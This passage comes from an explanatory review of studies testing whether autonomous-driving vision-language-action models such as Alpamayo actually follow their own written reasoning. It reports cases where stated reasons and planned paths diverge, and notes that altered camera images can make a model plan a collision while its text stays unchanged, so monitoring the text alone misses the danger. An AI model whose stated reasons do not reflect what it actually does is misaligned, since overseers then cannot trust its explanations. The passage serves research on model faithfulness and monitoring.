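For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. On average, deleting the reasoning or replacing it with filler moved their paths by 15.65% of the blanking effect, while changing the decision moved them by 3.26%. AutoVLA was somewhat more sensitive to meaning than this average suggests. Rewriting its decision moved its path by 8% of the blanking effect on DriveLM and 10% on PhysicalAI-AV.

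Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. All three changes of decision affected its path, by 14.48% to 19.46% of the blanking effect, but deleting the text had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it. The model therefore seems to plan much the same path with or without its own sentence, changing course only when someone inserts a contradictory one. In ordinary driving, the sentence may mostly repeat what the model would have done anyway.

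### How small is a small effect?

Blanking the cameras removes every lane marking, vehicle and traffic light at once, while a text edit changes one decision. A text edit might therefore have a smaller effect than blanking the cameras, even in a model that used its reasons properly.

The measured effect can also be compared with how far the path would move if the car fully obeyed the edited text. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and the edited text makes it brake gently, at 1 metre per second squared, instead of keeping its speed. Over 6.4 seconds, the length of an Alpamayo path, the two paths would be 6.8 metres apart on average. Compared with this hypothetical case, the largest effect on Alpamayo-1.5, 0.639 metres, looks small too. The same average could come from a car that shifts slightly in every scene, or from one that obeys fully in one scene out of ten and ignores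 the text in the rest.

It can also be correct for a model's driving to change little when its stated reason is edited. In one edit, Manalu and colleagues replace "stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" with a statement that the path is clear. The cameras still show the pedestrian, so a safe model should stop. The test can't distinguish a model that ignores its text from one that considers both text and images and correctly gives the images more weight.

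*VLADriveBench*, a study from Uber, reduces this conflict by testing models on empty simulated roads. When the researchers made Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning mention a car ahead, the distance it planned to cover in two seconds fell by 0.39 metres on average. When they inserted the text at every step of a closed-loop drive, the car had travelled 20.1 metres less after 5.9 seconds than with its own reasoning. A small effect on each plan can therefore add up as the car replans. The researchers treat their figures as upper limits because the simulator's images are unfamiliar to Alpamayo, which may make it rely more on text than it would on a real road.

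In the same study, ORION's text and path agreed more often than Alpamayo's, but the meaning of ORION's text did not control the path. Text that had accompanied braking shortened the planned distance by 0.437 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and a single repeated word shortened it by 0.846 metres. Agreement between text and path is therefore weak evidence that one produced the other.

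### Stated directions and erased objects

Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited reasons with the paths that accompanied them. In scenes where the text specified a move to the left or right, they checked which side the path ended on.

| Model and data | Path ended on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | – |
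| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

By this measure, the direction stated in the Alpamayo models' text predicted the direction of the car's path no better than chance. But the measure suits turns better than the small movements that Alpamayo often describes. If the car moves half a metre to the right around a parked truck on a road that bends left, its path still ends well to the left. On a straight road, the car may have passed the truck and returned to the middle of the lane before the path ends. Counting such movements properly would require measuring the car's distance from the lane's centre line as it passes the truck.

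AutoVLA's path usually matched its stated direction, but changing the decision in its text had little effect on the path. Its high score therefore doesn't show that the text controls the path, since both may follow the route instruction.

The object-removal test covered 157 objects named as the reason for acting in Alpamayo-1.5's output, 164 in Alpamayo-R1's and 104 in AutoVLA's. The researchers erased each object, including its shadows and reflections, from every camera image in which it appeared. Five people had rated samples of the edited images, and the chosen editing method averaged 4.61 out of 5.

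None of the reasons the models wrote afterwards treated the missing object as present, which is good evidence that the texts depend on the images. The paths did not always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to "nudge right" because of a stopped truck. With the truck gone, its text changed to nudging left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but no rate, so it is unclear how common they are.

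### Hazards that don't govern the path

A car may fail to brake because the model has no information about the hazard, because it can't plan a suitable stop, or because the information has too little influence on the plan. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, tried to separate these explanations in Alpamayo-1.5. They built pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether there was a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. In the scenes with an obstacle, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it.

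The model's internal visual features contained information about the obstacle. A simple classifier given only those features could tell the paired scenes apart almost perfectly (0.998, where 0.5 is guessing). Yet in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres away, the model produced paths that ran into it. The researchers point out that the planner may not use information that a classifier can recover.

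To find out what the planner did use, they removed or changed one input at a time in 120 real driving clips. Removing the car's recent motion changed how far ahead the planner intended to travel about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Replacing the reasoning with text from another clip had the smallest effect. The cameras mattered relatively more for sideways movement. These results also help interpret Manalu and colleagues' yardstick, because blanking the cameras has a modest effect on speed compared with removing the motion history.

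In another test, a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead was either in line with the lane or turned broadside across it. Turning it raised the share of reasons that called for a stop from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres, and in the wrong direction. In most plans at 8 metres, the car already braked nearly to a standstill, so there was little room for a stronger response. Turning the vehicle also changed the image, and the researchers treat the result only as supporting evidence.

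The evidence from real roads is weaker than it first appears. In 273 recorded situations, the planned distance correlated with the car's speed at 0.645 and with the distance to a stationary object ahead at only 0.009. But most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb that the car had no need to brake for, so a good planner's output would also have depended little on how far away they were.

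The closed-loop tests are more convincing because the car had time to react. One test put a stopped vehicle 40 metres ahead of the car in 24 reconstructed street scenes. Front collisions rose from about a quarter of the drives to about four-fifths, although gentle braking would have been enough to avoid the vehicle. In a second test, a moving car ahead came to a stop. Alpamayo-1.5 had to brake to avoid it in 24 scenes, and in 13 of them it slowed down but still hit the car.

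### One sentence, many paths

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Same, Act Differently*, measured how much a reader can learn about the planned path from the text alone. They gave 1,181 of Alpamayo's reasons to a separate language model and had it predict whether the car would come to a stop within 6.4 seconds on the planned path. The predictions were right for 84.3% of the clips.

Only 24.5% of the paths came to rest, so always predicting "no stop" would have been right 75.5% of the time. The text still helped predict stops, since 63.6% of the paths came to rest when the reader predicted a stop, compared with 5.76% otherwise. These figures imply that the reader predicted a stop for roughly 380 clips and that the car kept moving in about 140 of them. Some of those cars may have been slowing for a stop beyond the end of the path.

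The 1,181 clips shared only 258 different reasons. For 36.9% of the clips, the same sentence also appeared with the opposite outcome. The most common reason, keeping a distance from the vehicle directly ahead, accompanied 245 paths ranging from 10.1 to 208 metres. Keeping a distance can mean stopping in a queue or following at motorway speed, so the sentence is true in both cases but doesn't tell a passenger which to expect.

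Feng and colleagues also showed that deliberately altered camera images can lead Alpamayo to plan a collision while its text stays identical, so monitoring the text alone can't establish that a path is safe.

Manalu, Cercola and Feng and their colleagues all found that Alpamayo's text responds to the scene but leaves much of the path undetermined. Their studies edited the text, changed the hazard and read the text without the images, so the finding doesn't depend on one kind of measurement. The text does have some effect, since contradictory decisions moved Alpamayo-1.5's path. The evidence comes mainly from one family of models, but Cercola and colleagues found a similar failure in Senna. It chose to slow down or stop in 12% of scenes whether or not there was a hazard, even though its output often described the stopped vehicle.

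### Rewards for consistency

One attempted fix is to reward a model when its text and path match, as NVIDIA did with *Alpamayo-R1*. The tests offer some support for this. Alpamayo-1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning to improve the match, responded more consistently to changes in meaning than the version of R1 without that training. In *VLADriveBench*, R1's responses were three to five times weaker.

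It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the rewards. Manalu and colleagues say the two models differ only in this later training, but according to *VLADriveBench*, Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and learned from more data. The effect also depends on what is rewarded. Song and colleagues' reinforcement learning rewarded accurate positions and speeds and a correct output format, but not agreement between the reasoning and the path, and it did not make planning depend on the reasoning.

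Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, used a stricter reward. Their planner writes a scene description, a justification and a decision before it produces a path. A second model, a critic called Pinocchio, estimates the probability that each of five links is consistent:

- images and description;
- description and justification;
- justification and decision;
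- decision and path;
- justification and path.

The reward gives equal weight to accuracy, consistency and following the required format. The first two parts are

−ADE + Σ log cᵢ

where ADE is the average displacement error and cᵢ is the critic's probability for link i. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the second term is about −0.5. If one drops to 0.1, it becomes about −2.7, so a single clear contradiction is costly even when the other links are sound.

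The researchers trained versions of the planner on US driving and tested them on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

| Training | Path error | All five links consistent | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Reward for an accurate path | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Reward for reasons like the labels | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Reward from the critic | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 71.1% |

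The critic improved consistency but slightly increased the path error. However, Google's Gemini model both labelled the critic's training examples and graded the results, so part of the gain may reflect how Gemini tends to judge. Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link.

Foutter and colleagues then inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 images. The planner trained with the critic gave a suitable reason and a matching path in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The researchers describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is between about five scenes and three. They also acknowledge that a planner can pass every consistency check without using the text to compute its path, and that they have not yet tested their planner in a closed loop.

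### Checking or correcting the path while driving

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) also proposes comparing the path with the text while the car is driving. A monitor could catch a path that accelerates while the text calls for a stop, but it would detect less when the text is vague, since nearly any path behind another vehicle is consistent with "keep distance". A monitor that looks only for contradictions would also miss cases where the text omits a pedestrian and the car doesn't brake for them.

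Cercola and colleagues instead corrected the path directly. They added a correction to each of the small steps in which Alpamayo's path generator builds a path:

new path = old path + usual step − η∇E

Here E is a penalty that rises as the path extends beyond a safe stopping point, ∇E is the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, and η sets the strength of the correction. In a made-up example, the centre of a stopped car is 20 metres ahead. Subtracting half its length, the front part of the moving car and a safety margin leaves a safe stopping point at 12 metres. A path that reaches 15 metres gets a substantial penalty, and the correction pulls it back, while a path that stops at 10 metres gets almost no penalty.

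Given the exact position and size of each obstacle, this reduced the share of paths that hit one from 58.1% to 14.5%. All the remaining failures were at 8 metres, where there wasn't enough room to stop. In the closed-loop test with the stopping car, collisions fell from 13 of 24 to none. Alpamayo-1.5's earlier failures therefore weren't due to an inability to plan a safe stop.

This is the clearest closed-loop success among the repairs, but the researchers gave the system the obstacle's position and kept the correction on throughout. In open-loop tests at new simulated sites, they instead estimated the position from the model's own visual features, and the best version reduced the share of paths that ran into obstacles from 65.0% to 11.7%. The estimates didn't transfer to the reconstructed streets used for the closed-loop tests, and even after retraining there, they didn't reliably distinguish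 a stopped car from a moving one.

The correction also links the path to the obstacle without using the written reason, so a car could stop safely while its display still shows a reason for driving on.
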